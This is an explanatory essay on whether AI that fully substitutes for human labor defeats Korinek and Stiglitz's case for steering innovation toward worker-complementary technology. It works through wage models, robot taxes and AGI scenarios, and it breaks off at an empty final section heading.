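# Does AGI's full substitution for labor defeat Korinek and Stiglitz's case for steering innovation?

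## The case for steering innovation and the objection from AGI

Steering innovation means using taxes, subsidies, research funding or persuasion to change which technologies people develop, not only how fast they develop them. Since 2020 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that policy should steer toward labor-complementary innovation, which raises the value of an extra hour of human work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform. AGI poses a difficulty for the case for steering because, if machines can do everything, there may be no direction of innovation left that would help workers.

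Under full substitution, machines can perform every task and a worker is, at the margin, just another unit of capital. Steering innovation can then raise wages only by keeping machines out of work they could do. The case for steering before that point still holds, because as long as some tasks need people, the choice of technology changes what those people earn.

### The premise and the versions of the argument

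The argument has changed across several versions with the same title. Korinek presented it in conference slides in March 2020, and Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), *Steering Technological Progress*, developed it into a full draft that April. The fullest early statement is the August 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), *Steering Technological Progress*, in which the government cannot transfer money between people at all. The May 2025 version, by Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), allows transfers at a cost and considers what happens as labor loses value. The March 2026 version does both too, and in it Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering first grow and then decline past a threshold.

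The 2021 draft starts from the premise that an economy should offer well-paying jobs to everyone able to work. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons. Jobs provide income, and governments may find it politically difficult to sustain the large transfers that displaced workers would need. Jobs also provide identity, pride and meaning. On transfers, Korinek cites an estimate in the policy memo *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that giving every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. On the value of jobs beyond income, he cites studies in which people who lost their jobs suffered worse physical and mental health, withdrew from social life and saw their children do less well in education.

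The cost estimate shows that a basic income is expensive at the output of the late 2010s, but one might still be affordable in an economy that AGI had made much richer. Most of the later argument depends on that difference.

### The model

Each person in the 2021 model owns labor, capital or both, and lives on the income from them. A technology setting, written A, determines how much the economy produces and how much each factor of production earns. An imagined planner chooses the setting that maximizes the weighted sum of everyone's well-being.

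Suppose first that the planner can redistribute money at no cost. The planner chooses the technology that yields the most output, regardless of who receives it, which economists call production efficiency. The planner then divides the proceeds so that an extra dollar would do the same weighted good for everyone. Technology policy therefore doesn't need to address distribution. Competitive firms would also choose the output-maximizing technology on their own, but the market wouldn't redistribute the proceeds this way.

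Now take the transfers away. This constrained planner can change people's incomes only by changing what their labor and capital earn, and that depends on technology. The best setting satisfies the condition

Σᵢ θᵢ × u′(cᵢ) × (∂w/∂A · ℓᵢ) = 0

The sum runs over all people i. The welfare weight θᵢ measures how much the planner cares about person i. The marginal utility u′(cᵢ) is how much one more dollar of consumption benefits that person, which is more for the poor than for the rich. The last term is the technology's effect on the person's earnings, where ∂w/∂A is the change in each factor's pay when the technology shifts a little and ℓᵢ is the amount of each factor the person owns.

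For example, suppose the planner weighs a worker and a capital owner equally, and a dollar does three times as much good for the worker as for the owner. A shift in technology that gives the worker $1 and costs the owner $2 reduces total output by $1, but the planner accepts it because the worker's gain counts as three and the owner's loss as two. The planner keeps shifting technology in this direction until giving the worker another dollar would cost the owner $3.

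A government could lead private firms to the same point with a tax on technologies:

τ = −∂w/∂A · E[ℓᵢ × (u′(cᵢ) − E u′)]

Here E is the average over people, using the planner's weights. The inner bracket compares the value of a dollar to person i with its average value. If we multiply the bracket by how much of a factor each person owns and average over everyone, the result is positive for a factor that mostly poor people own. Because of the minus sign, τ is then a subsidy if the technology raises that factor's pay and a tax if the technology lowers it.

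Korinek and Stiglitz place most real policymakers somewhere between a planner who can redistribute income without cost and one who cannot redistribute it at all. They also split a new technology's effect on factor incomes into two parts: an equal proportional change for every factor, and a shift of income from one factor to another that leaves total output unchanged. Steering is worthwhile only because of this shift.

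The model accounts for meaning by adding a term for how pleasant or unpleasant a technology makes work. Firms pay only for output and ignore this term, but the planner would give up some output for better work. As people receive more money from sources other than work, such as a universal basic income, the planner gives more weight to the quality of work and less to wages.

### How many tasks to automate

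The 2021 draft applies the model to automation. Production consists of many tasks, machines perform a fraction A of them, and people perform the rest. With K units of capital and L units of labor, output is

Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

Capital owners receive the fraction A of output and workers receive 1−A. Output is highest when A equals capital's fraction of total inputs. Korinek and Stiglitz give no numbers, so the arithmetic below applies their formula to an economy with capital K = 0.7 and labor L = 0.3.

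| Tasks that machines perform | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (efficient) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 34% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Automating 60% of tasks instead of 70% lowers output by about 2.2% and raises workers' income by almost a third. The loss is small because output changes very little near its peak. Reducing automation by another ten percentage points lowers output by a further 6% of its original level and raises workers' income by less. A planner who weighs the two groups equally would stop reducing automation at about 60%, if a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income. Even a planner who cared only about workers would stop at about 34%, because below that point the economy shrinks faster than the workers' share of it grows.

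In this example, as with AGI, machines can take over any task. At the efficient point output is K + L, so a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. The planner raises wages by keeping machines out of some tasks. Korinek and Stiglitz mention that inventing new tasks for people could also achieve this.

### Why helping workers need not raise their pay

In their January 2022 slides on the same paper, Korinek and Stiglitz contrast two Google products. Google Maps let millions of people earn money as drivers because they no longer had to know the streets. Waymo's driverless cars threaten to put millions of drivers out of work. The 2021 draft gives reasons to distrust the simple rule this contrast suggests, which is to favor technology that assists people over technology that replaces them.

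Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, consider a firm where an AI tool makes each worker 10% more productive. If the firm cannot sell more than before, it needs roughly a tenth fewer workers. If it cuts its price and customers buy much more, it may keep all its workers or hire more. The tool assists workers in both cases, but whether they gain depends on demand for the product.

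The same problem arises for the economy as a whole, where it depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. Economists call inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. In the draft's formula, with an elasticity of one half and equal amounts of labor and capital, doubling the productivity of labor raises output by a third but lowers the wage by 11%. The wage falls because effective labor becomes plentiful relative to machines, which are then the bottleneck. Doubling the productivity of capital instead raises output by the same third and the wage by 78%.

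A planner who wants higher wages should improve the machines if capital and labor are gross complements, and the workers if they are gross substitutes. Korinek and Stiglitz slightly overstate the point when they write that an elasticity below one results in lower returns to labor. At such an elasticity, improving the workers lowers wages relative to the return on capital, but wages fall outright only if the elasticity is also smaller than capital's share of income.

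Korinek and Stiglitz's conclusions about particular technologies depend heavily on this number. In April 2020 they assumed gross substitutes and listed ride-hailing platforms such as Uber among the innovations that increase demand for labor. By August 2020 they considered gross complements more plausible, and the 2021 draft uses ride-hailing as the example of a technology that seems to have lowered the returns to labor. If two specialists can reverse their judgment of a familiar technology, officials will struggle to judge one that doesn't exist yet.

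### The policy levers

The measures in the 2021 draft range from persuasion to taxation. Inventors and entrepreneurs who want to do good could get better guidance on how their products affect workers. Unions and works councils could have a say in which technologies a company adopts. Korinek and Stiglitz support this proposal with a separate result: firms gain from technology that makes workers easy to replace, even if it reduces output somewhat, because replaceable workers have little bargaining power. Public funders of AI research could consider its effect on workers. Governments could also tax labor less, since high taxes on labor encourage firms to use less of it, and could tax or subsidize particular innovations directly.

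A model in the 2022 slides gives some support to the case for using research funding to steer innovation. In the model, scientists work either on general productivity or on automation. General research always raises the wages of unskilled workers, but moving scientists into automation lowers those wages once machines substitute closely enough for unskilled labor.

Later proposals are more specific. Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, suggests targeted taxes on technologies that purely replace labor. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, consider nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. All of these proposals require someone to predict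 how an invention will affect wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) concede this difficulty and suggest that governments could commit in advance to act once an innovation's effects are clear.

### The objection

Some critics doubt that society has a choice at all. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the decision between automating jobs and assisting workers a "false choice", because agents that fully replace human labor will be so useful that somebody will inevitably build them. The three write for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, and usefulness alone does not prove that taxes or law could never change the timing. The objection from AGI does not depend on inevitability. It grants that governments can steer, and asks what steering would achieve once AGI exists:

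1. AI can perform every task that people can perform, including any new task that an inventor might create for them.
2. An employer can therefore give any task to a person or to a machine, and will not pay the person more than the machine would cost. This is full substitution.
3. An innovation that makes an hour of human work more productive makes an hour of machine work more productive too. It may raise the returns to both, but it does not shift income from the owners of machines to workers.
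4. Moving away from the output-maximizing technology costs output, and only a shift of income toward poorer people can justify that cost.
5. So under full substitution, steering for the sake of wages gives up output and gets nothing for it.

Korinek and Suh give a reason to think that new tasks will not protect workers from automation. They break jobs into very small units of mental work and argue that a new occupation only recombines old units. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI. A machine that can perform every unit can therefore perform the new occupation from its first day.

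Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the same change in terms of elasticity. While AI is a tool, AI and human thinking are gross complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Once AI can do all essential tasks alone, the two become substitutes and human input is no longer essential.

The third premise is the weakest of the five. Some improvements, such as better schooling, might help people and not machines, and by the 2021 draft's own result, a planner should improve workers when labor and capital are gross substitutes. To close this gap, the objector must also claim that machines will keep getting cheaper, because full substitution alone does not make wages collapse. If a machine that does an accountant's work costs $100,000 a year to run, an accountant can still earn up to $100,000. Korinek and Juelfs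 (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, consider a scenario in which ever more intelligent machines drive down wages, and their ultimate concern is that labor becomes economically redundant. In the extreme case, machines work so cheaply that the market value of human labor approaches zero, and even schooling that doubles a person's productivity adds almost nothing to their wage.

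A government could still hold machines back by decree, as the planner does in the task example, and Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers significant gains. But the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output, which a government able to make transfers could use to pay workers directly.

The first paragraph of Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft reports that many technologists expect AI to "perform all jobs more cheaply than the subsistence cost of human labor", which could make labor economically redundant even before its market value came close to zero. They called such predictions speculative and built a model in which labor never loses its value. They didn't add a variable that lets its value fall to zero until the 2025 version.

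## The case for the objection: wages when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh model how wages change as machines take over more of the tasks people do. Their results support the objection to steering, with two limits. Wages fall a long way in the model but approach zero only if some other resource is scarce. A society can also keep wages up by reserving tasks for people, though the cost of doing so grows with the stock of machines.

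### From scarce labor to full substitution

The model ranks the small tasks that make up jobs by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do the task. By this measure, walking over uneven ground is far more complex than adding up a column of numbers, although people walk without thinking. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and only people can do the rest. This threshold, the automation frontier, rises exponentially, as computing power has. The tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

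Wages depend on how the fraction of tasks that machines can do, Φ, compares with capital's fraction of all inputs, K/(K+L). While Φ is smaller, machines are plentiful in the tasks open to them and people are thinly spread over the rest. Labor is scarce, and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. Once Φ reaches K/(K+L), too few human-only tasks remain to keep everyone in better-paid work. Some people then work alongside machines on tasks that either could do, and output becomes

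Y = A(K + L)

Here A is the economy's general productivity, whereas in Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft it stood for the technology setting. A unit of labor and a unit of capital each earn A, no matter how strongly the tasks complement one another.

Suppose a government subsidizes an innovation that raises A by 10%. The wage and the return on capital both rise by 10%, so workers' share of income stays at L/(K+L). If the government subsidizes more automation instead, output, pay and workers' share all stay the same, because firms already use people and machines interchangeably.

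This result comes partly from Korinek and Suh's assumption that innovations help people and machines equally. Their general formula lets people and machines differ in how efficiently they do each task, but they then set both efficiencies to one. An innovation that doubled what a person could do in an hour and left machines unchanged would double the wage under full substitution.

### How wages rise and then fall

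Automation raises wages before it lowers them. The wages in the table below come from Korinek and Suh's formula and starting values (capital of 4.6, labor of 1 and productivity of 0.5), with capital held fixed as machines take over more tasks. Korinek and Suh do not report these wages.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
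| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At first, automation puts abundant capital to use, and output rises fast enough to raise wages. Later, displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, and the crowding outweighs the gain in output. The wage falls by about 64%, from 1.40 to a low of 0.50 when machines can do 82% of tasks.

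Building more machines makes labor scarce again and moves the peak in wages to a higher level of automation. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, automation spreads to 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages grow almost as fast.

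In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, and two AGI scenarios use the ends of that range. If AGI takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. In both scenarios, the wage ends at 0.5 and output growth settles at 18% a year. Capital then doubles about every four years while the wage stays at 0.5, so the labor share goes to zero.

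In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large fraction of tasks, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario, but by about year 9 the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages start to recover. A period in which people and machines are interchangeable at the margin can therefore be temporary, and a government would be wrong to conclude from it that steering innovation no longer matters.

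These simulations treat all workers as alike. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, those whose skills machines have matched earn only A, while wages keep rising for those who can still do tasks beyond the machines' reach. So the objection could hold for most of the workforce while a shrinking group of highly skilled people still gains from automation.

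### Whether machines will take over every task

The AGI scenarios assume that the tasks people can do have some maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh base this on the human brain's finite computing capacity. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that a computer with the right software would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to match the brain. The fastest publicly known supercomputer in 2022 was a thousand times faster than that, at a reported cost of over $1 billion. If human tasks do have a maximum complexity, machines that can do increasingly complex tasks will eventually be able to do all of them.

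The business-as-usual scenario assumes instead that the supply of ever more complex tasks never ends. Korinek and Suh find that wages may then rise forever, but only if automation is slow enough. In their calibration, wage growth rises with the pace of automation until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation then slows wage growth. At 12% a year, wages grow by 12% in the long run, and at 15%, they grow by 6%. Above 18%, tasks are automated faster than capital accumulates, and the wage falls to 0.5 even though some tasks always need people. Korinek repeats this warning in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

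For paces between 9% and 18%, the labor share must tend to zero, because wages grow more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh's appendix implies this result, although they state that the share tends to one.

Other economists doubt that the amount of work for people to do is fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that innovation also creates tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, and that these new tasks always raise labor demand and the labor share. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding that 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, add that new work creates new kinds of expertise that employers pay a premium for, and they think this helps explain why the labor share held up for so long.

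Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. The historical evidence cannot settle this, because it comes from a time when machines could not do the new work. The wage premium in new jobs lasted while few people had the required skill and faded as the skill spread through the workforce, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*. If an AI system could learn the skill as soon as the job appeared, the premium might hardly exist. The record does give some reason to expect full automation to come more slowly than a list of today's jobs would suggest, though Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the creation of new tasks has weakened over the past three decades. Autor thinks it is too soon to tell how AI will affect the workplace, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*.

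Estimates of how easily AI substitutes for people have the same limitation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that at plausible elasticities of substitution, automation raises wages even as it shifts income toward capital. Wages fall only at elasticities above the range of existing estimates, and perfect substitution is the extreme case. This is good news for the years before AGI, but it does not answer the objection, because the estimates describe economies in which many tasks still need people.

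### How far wages could fall

The wage of 0.5 depends on the assumption that the economy can keep adding machines without running short of anything else. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption by including a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Each new machine then adds less output than the one before, and people stop adding to the capital stock when its return just covers depreciation and the reward savers require for waiting. The wage falls with that return and, with Korinek and Suh's parameter values, would settle at 0.14.

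Even slow, business-as-usual automation then eventually hurts workers. When the fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. The labor share settles at a low level above zero because capital stops growing.

In the same equations, the value of labor would approach zero only if some resource were fixed. Without a fixed resource, doubling the machines' efficiency would raise their return and leave the wage at 0.5. With one, it would halve the wage to 0.07, and each further doubling would halve it again. Korinek and Juelfs similarly expect labor to become redundant because machines will turn energy and raw materials into output ever more efficiently than people can. The strongest form of the objection therefore requires a scarce resource as well as AGI.

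If automated research speeds up discovery, however, productivity A rises, and under full substitution the wage rises with it. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, automated research and growing capital reinforce each other until output and wages rise without limit. They expect fixed resources to stop this eventually, but they don't model the two effects together, so the long-run direction of wages remains uncertain. Even if faster research raised wages, it would not restore the case for steering toward labor, because it also raises the return on capital.

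Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) seems at first to contradict the prediction that wages collapse. Computing power is the scarce input in his model. He divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. A person can earn no more than the value of the computing power needed to replicate their work. As computing power expands, labor's share of income goes to zero, as it does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

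Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they produced before, so in a competitive economy their work must add at least as much to output outside it. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, workers in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for it, and wages can fall. Restrepo expects this effect to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of such resources.

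The two results are consistent because they start from different points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where nothing is automated and the wage is 0.50. The wage is also 0.50 under full automation. His proof therefore does not rule out a fall from the 1.40 that workers earn when machines already do 61% of tasks. Much of that 1.40 reflects the scarcity of human skill, and Restrepo agrees that this premium disappears, with a sudden drop in the wage, if a new algorithm takes over the last task that a group of workers could do.

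The transition is gentler if AI can do the work but there is too little computing power to run it widely. Total wages then rise throughout, even though some groups' wages fall for a time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world has the computing power of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This makes an early shortage plausible, although AI may need much less computation than a brain for many jobs.

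### Reserving tasks for people

Korinek and Suh distinguish the tasks machines can do from the tasks society allows them to do. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that machines could do but society reserves for humans, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages can keep growing after AGI.

Korinek and Suh also derive the constant pace of automation that maximizes long-run wage growth. With their parameter values, that pace is 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages then grow by 18% a year. Automation at this pace is nine times as fast as under business as usual, so a government concerned only with wages would still want a great deal of it. In the 20-year AGI scenario, such a government would not intervene until year 14. But by their formula, the labor share tends to zero even at the 9%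 pace.

The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but as capital grows, it eventually eliminates almost all of what the economy could produce. Suppose AGI exists and the government reserves 30% of tasks for people. With capital of 4.6, the formula behind the table gives a rise in the wage from 0.50 to 1.17. Workers' income rises by 0.67 units, while output falls by 0.26 units, or 9%. With ten times as much capital, the same rule raises the wage from 0.50 to 4.44. Workers' income then rises by 3.9 units, but output falls by 18.5 units, from 23.5 to 5.0, or 79%. The loss is much larger because the small number of people available for the reserved tasks limits how much the huge stock of machines can produce.

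People may keep doing some work even if no rule reserves it for them. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, live performance and crafts might stay human because computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. He is less sure that people will insist on a human touch for its own sake, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. Pay in such jobs would stay below the cost of automating them, so workers could keep these jobs but would not see their wages rise.

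Korinek and Juelfs give three conditions for nostalgic jobs to survive. First, people must be able to tell a human from a machine, which may become difficult if a robot priest can pass as human by making small deliberate mistakes. Second, they must keep preferring the human even when the machine does better. That preference would be hard to defend in a courtroom if artificial judges were more accurate and less biased, or on the roads if driverless cars killed far fewer people. Third, customers must have enough income, from work or capital, to pay for human services. If too few such jobs remain, competition for them could drive wages below what a person needs to live.

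## The reply: steer first, redistribute later

In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz left open how a government should combine steering with an imperfect redistributive system. They answer that question in later versions, and in doing so concede part of the objection. In the May 2025 version, they find that steering becomes more desirable when labor starts to lose value, but that beyond a threshold it becomes less effective and policy should shift toward redistribution. They reach the same result in the 2026 version.

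### Steering when transfers are costly

In the 2025 model the government can tax some people and pay others, but it wastes some of the money, and each further dollar wastes more than the last. The planner chooses transfers and technology together. The best technology satisfies

∂Y/∂A = Σᵢ φ′(Tᵢ) × (∂w/∂A · ℓᵢ)

Y is output, Tᵢ is the tax person i pays, and φ′(Tᵢ) is the fraction of the last dollar of that tax that is wasted. The final term is the technology's effect on person i's earnings, as in the 2021 condition. If transfers waste nothing, the right-hand side is zero and the planner picks the technology that yields the most output.

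Suppose the government wastes a fifth of the last dollar it takes from a capital owner. It must then collect $1.25 to give a worker $1. A shift in technology that raises the worker's pay by $1 and costs the owner less than $1.25 is cheaper than the transfer, so the planner accepts it. Once transfers are possible, steering has to waste less than the tax system does, whereas in the earlier example without transfers, the planner accepted a loss to the owner of up to $3.

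Some steering nearly always passes this test, because the first small step away from the efficient technology sacrifices almost no efficiency. Korinek (2026) concludes in *Transformative AI*, a Bank of England keynote, that complementing redistribution with steering is efficient whenever redistribution is costly.

### Why steering gains value before it loses it

Korinek and Stiglitz then add a parameter that scales the productivity of one kind of labor from 1 down to 0. They assume that this labor belongs mostly to poorer people and that steering can raise its pay. As the parameter falls, two things happen:

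- Workers earn less, so the planner pays them larger transfers. Each extra dollar of transfers wastes more than the last, which makes a dollar of pay more valuable as a replacement.
- Technology has less effect on what workers earn. If an hour of work is worth half as much, the same improvement in technology adds roughly half as much to the wage.

The threshold is where these two effects balance. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. The same act of steering adds $1 to a worker's pay when labor has its full value, and proportionally less as labor loses value. Meanwhile, the waste per dollar of transfers rises from 10 cents to 50.

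| Productivity of labor | Waste in transferring one more dollar | Pay added by steering | Waste avoided by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 cents | $1.00 | 10 cents |
| 0.8 | 18 cents | $0.80 | 14 cents |
| 0.6 | 26 cents | $0.60 | 16 cents |
| 0.4 | 34 cents | $0.40 | 14 cents |
| 0.2 | 42 cents | $0.20 | 8 cents |
| 0 | 50 cents | $0 | 0 cents |

In this example, steering is worth most when labor has lost about 40% of its value. When labor has lost all its value, technology cannot change what workers earn, so the wage motive for steering disappears.

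The early rise depends on how quickly transfers become more wasteful. If the waste started at 30 cents and rose to 50, the benefit of steering would start three times as high but fall from the beginning. A country with a poor tax system might therefore have the strongest reason to steer before labor loses any value. Economic growth could also weaken the early rise, because a transfer that strains the budget today would be a smaller fraction of output in an economy made much richer by AI, and might waste less.

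In his keynote, Korinek says only that steering becomes "less powerful and less desirable" as labor's role declines, and he does not mention the early rise.

### A tax on robots

The 2025 version also includes a model of robot taxation, which shows what happens to one particular policy as machines get cheaper. Robots replace workers perfectly, as they would under full substitution, and each costs c to use. Korinek and Stiglitz give the model in symbols. If capital receives half of output, output is

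Y = √(K(L + R))

where R is the number of robots. The arithmetic below sets capital K and labor L to one.

Without robots, the wage is 0.50. If a robot costs less than that, firms add robots until one more is worth only what it costs. Since a firm can use a robot in place of any worker, the wage falls to the cost of a robot, c. A tax on robots raises what firms pay for them, and the wage rises with it. The government pays the revenue to workers. The table shows the effect of a 20% tax at three robot costs. Net output is output minus the cost of the robots.

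| Cost of a robot | Wage before and after the tax | Revenue paid to workers | Capital owners' income before and after | Change in net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0 | 0.56, 0.50 | −0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.00, 0.83 | −2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.68 | 5.00, 4.17 | −2.8% |

When a robot costs 0.45, the tax keeps robots out, and workers gain only through higher pay. At a cost of 0.25, the wage rises by 0.05 and the tax raises 0.09 in revenue, so higher pay accounts for about a third of workers' gain. At a cost of 0.05, the wage rises by only 0.01 while revenue is 0.68, so higher pay accounts for less than 2% of the gain and the rest comes from transfers.

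At both lower costs, capital owners lose $1.20 for every $1 that workers gain. The robot tax is therefore better than an ordinary transfer only if the transfer wastes more than a sixth of what the government collects. The amount of capital is fixed in this model, so a direct tax on its owners would raise the same money without discouraging the use of robots.

A planner who cared only about workers would tax robots far more heavily. In this example, the planner would keep all robots out until their cost fell to 0.25, then let them in and tax them at 100%. With robots at 0.05, a ban would give workers 0.50, while the 100% tax would give them 1.30, of which only 0.10 would be wages. So even a government that put no value on capital owners' incomes would do better to stop protecting jobs once robots were cheap enough.

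### What remains to steer

Technology also affects people in ways other than through their incomes. The 2025 model includes its direct effect on each person's well-being and its effect on how unpleasant work is. If transfers cost nothing, the planner gives up output whenever people would together pay more for improvements in these than the output is worth. For example, if a change in technology lowers output by $100 and 60 people would each pay $2 for the improvement, or $120 in total, the planner makes the change.

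Each person has some value of labor below which they stop working, unless they would work for its own sake. This fits the finding of Korinek and Juelfs that society should phase out work gradually, starting with workers who have low productivity and low job satisfaction. When labor is worth nothing, the effect of technology on earnings drops out of the planner's condition, and what remains depends on whether people still want to work:

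- If even the first hour of work is unpleasant, nobody works, and the planner steers only toward technologies that improve people's lives directly.
- If some people enjoy working enough to do it without pay, the planner also considers how technology affects the quality of their work.

In the 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz expected future steering to focus on the non-monetary rewards of jobs. By 2025 they had broadened the aim to human well-being, including that of people who no longer have jobs.

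Steering toward well-being would still be difficult. A government can observe wages, but it would have to estimate how much a technology adds to people's lives beyond what they pay for it. Markets already reward companies for products that buyers enjoy, so intervention is most clearly justified where a technology affects people other than the buyer. In his keynote, Korinek separates taxes on harms to others, including safety risks, from steering that aims to change the distribution of income. The case for taxing these harms does not depend on the value of labor, so the objection from AGI does not affect it.

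### Whether steering buys time

Korinek defends near-term steering partly as preparation for a future in which steering no longer works. In his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he argues that societies rely on work to distribute income and would struggle to replace that system quickly. Steering innovation toward labor would keep the system working and "buy time" to build institutions that could share the income from machines. He regards the two strategies as complementary, over different time horizons.

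Other economists have found reasons to intervene temporarily in automation. *Inefficient Automation* (2022) concludes that firms automate without fully allowing for the time displaced workers need to find new work. Those workers want to borrow until their incomes recover, but many cannot. The government could correct this without taxing automation if its transfers fully relieved the workers' need to borrow. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that the United States should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer move to other occupations, are still in the labor force. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero. But younger workers in that model can choose non-routine occupations. AGI would remove that option, so protection that ended when one generation retired would leave the next without any.

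The argument works only if steering delays labor's loss of value, and the threshold result does not show that it does. In the 2025 model, labor loses value for reasons outside the planner's control, and the planner decides only how much to steer at each stage.

The robot example gives a rough idea of how long a tax could delay the fall in wages. If the cost of robots halves every two years, a 20% tax postpones each step in the fall by about six months, and a 100% tax postpones it by two years. If the cost halves only every ten years, the 20% tax postpones each step by more than two and a half years. A given tax therefore provides the shortest delay when progress is fastest, which is when a government would most need the delay. Holding the wage at 0.25 while the cost of a robot fell from 0.25 to 0.05 would require a 400% tax, and net output would be 63% lower than without the tax. Steering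 research could delay the fall in wages for longer than this if it slowed the fall in the cost of machines that replace workers.

### How much time there might be

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths for the American economy up to 2030. The working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. In the model, AI either automates a piece of work or helps a person do it, and new tasks may replace some of the ones people lose. The table gives the main assumptions and the results for the start of 2030, comparing GDP and wages with those in an economy without AI.

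| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use that automates work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

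In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues find no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

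The threshold result favors steering under these conditions. Workers need very large transfers, but they still receive 45% of income, so the choice of technology can change what they earn. Even the extreme scenario falls well short of full substitution.

It matters who loses, however, because Korinek and Stiglitz want to steer toward technologies that raise the pay of poorer people. The cognitive occupations include managers and professionals, while the occupations whose pay rises by a third include cleaners, farm workers and construction workers. A planner who followed the 2021 or 2025 condition might welcome that shift in pay among workers and object only to the shift from labor to capital. The model leaves out many differences between individual workers, as well as rapid progress in robotics, which could erase manual workers' gains. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the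 scenarios and, largely because of robotics, do not extend them past 2030.

The average wage also depends on how fast the economy can add capital. If capital responds much less to higher returns than the main version assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above it.

One further run suggests that the direction of AI matters as well as its power. Korinek and colleagues keep AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains at the substantial scenario's level, but assume that 90% of AI use automates work and that no new tasks appear. GDP still ends 7.2% above its path without AI. But restoring the income of cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain in GDP, compared with about a fifth in the substantial scenario by the paper's figures. Part of this difference comes from two other changes in the run, which make capital grow more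 slowly and new jobs harder to find.

### Whether governments could act quickly enough

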